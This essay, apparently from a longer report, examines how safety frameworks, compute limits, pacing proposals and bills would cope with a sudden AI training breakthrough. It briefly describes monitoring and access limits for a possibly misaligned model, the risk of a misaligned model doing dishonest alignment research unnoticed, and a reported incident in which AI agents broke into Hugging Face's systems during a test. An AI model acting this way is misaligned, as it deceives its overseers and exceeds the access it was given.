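DeepMind's safety plan defines the current paradigm broadly, as learning and search with growing compute and data. It gives systems that hardly learn and digital copies of human minds as examples of a different paradigm. A brain-like method might therefore count as part of the current paradigm, yet the plan might not work for it, because the plan concentrates on large general-purpose networks like today's. A stall in today's methods would be less of a problem for the plan, because AI would then be less dangerous too.

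### What a jump does to a testing schedule

A developer's safety framework lists dangerous abilities, describes tests for them, and sets out the protections each ability requires. A test measures what a model can do only at the time of testing, so the developer also needs a rule for when to test again and a safety margin for what might change between tests.

In their first frameworks, from 2023 and 2024, OpenAI planned to repeat its tests whenever effective compute had doubled, Anthropic whenever it had grown fourfold, and DeepMind aimed for every sixfold increase. Anthropic also designed its tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. The companies have since revised these frameworks, but the same arithmetic applies to any testing schedule based on effective compute. The table assumes that effective compute normally grows fiftyfold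 a year.

| Growth between tests | Time between tests | Test intervals in a hundredfold jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2 months | 6.6 |
| 4× | 4 months | 3.3 |
| 6× | 5.5 months | 2.6 |

Suppose a model is just below the warning level when Anthropic tests it. With steady progress, the next test comes after fourfold growth, which is within the sixfold margin between the warning and danger levels. A tenfold jump would take the next model past the danger level, and a hundredfold jump would take it to about 17 times that level. In either case, Anthropic would still test the model, but only after training it behind protections meant for a weaker one.

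A wider margin would be expensive. A hundredfold jump could come just before a test was due, when the model had already grown almost fourfold since the last one, so the warning would have to come at a four-hundredth of the dangerous level. At normal growth, a company would then pay for strong protections about 18 months before it needed them, while its rivals did not.

Testing takes fewer resources if developers do it when the method changes. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework called for new tests after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Developers usually scale up a new method in steps, and they could check for dangerous abilities after each step. Checks on the smaller runs would miss an ability that appears only in the largest run.

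Laws don't yet fill this gap. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, as Tam explains in *United States*, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. Those audits will check compliance only once a year, and at the current pace AI can change a lot between them.

### Which preparation works against which breakthrough?

A breakthrough could be an improvement to today's methods, a new method that needs a lot of compute, or a method cheap enough for a small group to use. The ratings in the table are judgements based on how each measure works.

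| Preparation | Improvement to today's methods | New method, many chips | New method, few chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards ready at any time | Strong | Partial | Weak unless the group adopts them |
| Research on possible successors | Little use | Useful | Useful if the group adopts it |
| Watching for early signs | Good with access to companies | Good with access to companies | Difficult |
| Limits on training compute | Partial | Strong | Very weak |
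| Restraint in publishing | Gains months | Gains months | Could gain years, but relies on the discoverers |
| Rules before release | Useful | Useful if they cover internal use | Weak |

DeepMind thinks powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so it wants "anytime" safeguards, which it could put in place quickly whenever it had to. It therefore favours measures that fit into existing training and leaves out research that might take many years to produce results.

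Some of these measures would survive a change of paradigm better than others. The plan's first line of defence is to train a model to behave well, which depends heavily on how the model learns. The second is to limit the model's access and monitor what it does, in case it is misaligned. This depends less on how the model works, but it is only meant to prevent severe harm. A misaligned model may still do poor or dishonest alignment research under these controls, and people may be unable to tell. Shah and colleagues also suggest using AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by repairing software flaws quickly, which helps no matter who makes the breakthrough.

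#### Research on systems that don't exist yet

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that alignment research can be useful far in advance. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the alignment of that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and act on their own, so he expects an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the danger. By the same reasoning, work on a successor that nobody has built should be even less productive.

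Some alignment research has to be done in sequence, so people who start only after a breakthrough might not finish in time. This is the best argument for doing some of it early, even though the date of a breakthrough is unknown.

A simple calculation suggests how many researchers should start working on successors to today's methods. Suppose the value of work on each kind of system rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, so the first few matter most. If there is a 10% chance that a successor will lead to superintelligence before today's methods do, then 10% of researchers should work on successors. If early work on an unknown system is worth only a third as much as work on today's systems, the share falls to about 4%. So even someone who thinks Byrnes is probably wrong has reason to support a small group, but moving most of the field would be a mistake.

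#### Early signs

Large companies can hide a breakthrough for a long time, as OpenAI did with reasoning training. Amodei proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees, so they can assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 and has begun working with such evaluators. An evaluator with this access at OpenAI in 2023 could have learned of the first convincing results more than a year before the public did.

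Evaluators would need to know the signs of a breakthrough. A strong sign would be a method whose advantage grows with each larger test, since this suggests a better scaling exponent. Another would be well-known researchers who suddenly stop publishing, since they may have found something they want to keep secret. Small groups are harder to watch because, even if their work is public, a paper with the key idea could look much like thousands of others until someone tries the idea at scale.

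#### Limits on compute

Governments can find and restrict large AI training runs because these need buildings full of specialised chips. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher, who both work at MIRI, want countries to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. They expect countries to need it for a "Halt", a global ban on developing and using the most advanced AI until researchers have good reason to think progress can safely resume.

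They compare this with three other courses. In their own judgment, the risk of losing control of AI is low with a Halt, medium if countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage, and high under either a US government project or light regulation. They acknowledge that a Halt would be hard to achieve, would delay the benefits of AI, and is not a complete strategy.

An undiscovered training method that needs only a few chips is a serious problem for a Halt. Barnett and Scher note that countries can probably detect one another's AI projects as long as training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. They also think a Halt might have to last decades. If there were a 2% chance each year that someone would find a method that needed so few chips, the chance over 20 years would be about 33%. A long Halt would therefore need to limit some research as well as chips.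 Barnett and Scher list protecting algorithmic secrets as a subject for study and ask what other controls exist.

Limits set in dollars have the same weakness. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the government order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that cost over $100 million to train, and only if an operator offering the system to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Byrnes imagines ten H100 chips running for two weeks, which would cost less than $34,000 even at $10 an hour per chip.

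A less extreme breakthrough could also let developers stay under the regulatory limit. If a new method were a hundred times as efficient, developers could match a $100 million model for $1 million. Regulators could lower the limit, but they would then have to supervise many more developers.

#### Secrecy and its costs

Holding back a new method gains the most time when few other people are close to the same idea. But it also keeps independent alignment researchers from studying the method, so a developer might do better to share it privately with some of them.

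Secrecy can also conflict with other safety measures. In *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project suggests that companies spend at least 25% of their compute on safety research and publish nearly all the code and results. Auditors then wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research, because few companies would use this compute to improve capabilities if rivals could read the results. But researchers might accidentally discover a much better way to train AI, and the proposal would call for publishing it unless one of the limited exceptions applied.

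#### Acting before release

Liability applies only after an accident, and a developer far ahead of its rivals may have less reason to fear it. Pre-release rules take effect sooner, but a company can use a new system internally for months before selling access. AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the US government early access to models for up to 30 days before wider release. The arrangement does not limit what companies can build.

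An incident in July 2026 shows what such rules can miss. During an internal OpenAI test involving an unreleased model, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Kill Switch Act followed two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing. For a breakthrough, the best time to check is before the first large training run, when the developer has evidence from smaller runs but has not yet built the dangerous system.

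### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want the means to carry out a slowdown later, but don't ask for one now. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

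Some signatories have doubts about their own request for tools to pace automated research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. This is a good reason to prepare when nobody knows the date, since a breakthrough might leave no time to design rules.

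#### Four ways to slow down

Lifland and colleagues responded to the letter by proposing four methods that the US government could use domestically. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their compute to serve customers. This would stop a covered company from training with a new method, but they treat it as a stopgap.

The second method sets minimum shares of compute, perhaps 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for everything else. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so its 5% would be 85,000. In two weeks, those chips could do about 8,000 times as much calculation as the training run that Byrnes imagines. The limit would slow ordinary progress considerably but leave plenty of compute for testing a new idea, so the government would also measure capabilities and adjust the shares.

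The third method makes companies wait, perhaps nine months, after training a model before they use it for AI research. The fourth sets a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, and has outside assessors enforce it. A limit on risk applies in principle to any kind of AI, but it depends on people's judgement, which would be least reliable just after a breakthrough. A limit of 1% a month is also not especially cautious, since it adds up to about 11% over a year.

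Lifland and colleagues think the government could require some form of pacing immediately, with little preparation, though preparation would make it less burdensome and more effective.

#### Amodei's waiting period

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) describes one of them, a 60-to-90-day ban on using new frontier models to train their successors. According to a Turkish report, Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, the ban would apply to models with substantially greater capabilities, and a qualified agency could extend it considerably.

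The wait between generations limits how often AI can improve itself. A 90-day wait would allow a company at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own models, with an exception for safety work, which would allow at most about 26 generations a year.

A waiting period does not limit how much better each generation can be. If people discovered a method that was a hundred times as efficient, the next model could still be far more capable than the last, and the wait would begin only once that model existed. Researchers would then have two or three months to study the new system before it helped build another. That time would be valuable if the danger came from the system's successors, but would help much less if the new system itself was already superintelligent.

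Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then.

#### Limits on results instead of compute

Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that companies agree not to cross certain limits until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, he would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

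perplexity = exp(average error per piece of text)

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between eight equally likely continuations. Better methods and more compute both lower perplexity, so a limit on perplexity would cover gains in efficiency that a limit on compute would miss. But it can't be applied to a system that doesn't predict text. Pachocki would also include other measurements, and has not said what the first limit should be.

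The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill by two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would give the government similar powers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider it the strongest of three serious proposals in Congress. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI, could require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model.

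A company with a much better method could make a huge advance while staying within a limit on compute. A limit on capabilities would apply to that advance, but the company might not know how capable a model was until it had trained it. To stay within the limit, it would have to increase the size of its training runs in small steps and stop if the results improved too fast.

Apart from emergency orders, which the government could issue almost immediately, most of the draft's measures would start after 18 months. If the hazard rate of a major breakthrough is 0.1 a year, there is about a 14% chance of one in that time.

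### Cost, capture and enforcement

President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown in September, writing that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). Even without bankruptcies, an unknown date makes restrictions expensive. If the chance of a breakthrough is 10% each year, the average wait is ten years, and a restriction that helps only when the breakthrough comes would cost money every year until then. Keeping evaluators, emergency powers and a few researchers ready costs far less than a permanent slowdown. But some of a slowdown's benefits don't depend on a breakthrough, because it also gives people more time to align today's models.

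Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that rules made for companies with large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and keep others out, Freedom Bunker reports. A bill that Anthropic circulated in October gives this worry some support. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that the bill reads like a victory for the company's business interests over its concern for safety, and that it arguably makes a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

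Under that bill, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control. Officials would find this very hard to prove for a new kind of AI that nobody had studied.

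Lawmakers usually guard against regulatory capture by exempting small companies. According to Baker Botts, a company falls under Anthropic's framework for the bill only if it builds very large models and also has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual research spending above $1 billion. The exemption protects newcomers, but it also leaves out the small groups most likely to use a cheap method. Removing it would mean that thousands of harmless projects needed lawyers, which would help the largest companies.

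Others think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. A ban on a level of ability would apply to every method, cheap or expensive, but officials would still have to discover that someone was about to reach that level.

Any strong law also faces political obstacles. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives.

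American rules would not bind other countries, but Lifland and colleagues expect them to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer methods to steal. Amodei would also tighten controls on chip exports. Neither measure would do much to slow China if its researchers independently discovered a method that needed little computing power.

Byrnes doubts that rules can control small-scale research anywhere. To stop it, governments would have to decide which ideas about learning were too risky to test, then supervise university laboratories and hobbyists with a few graphics cards. The best preparation for a breakthrough from such research may be alignment research that a small group could find, understand and use within weeks, and enough contact with these researchers that they would ask for help before their first large training run.
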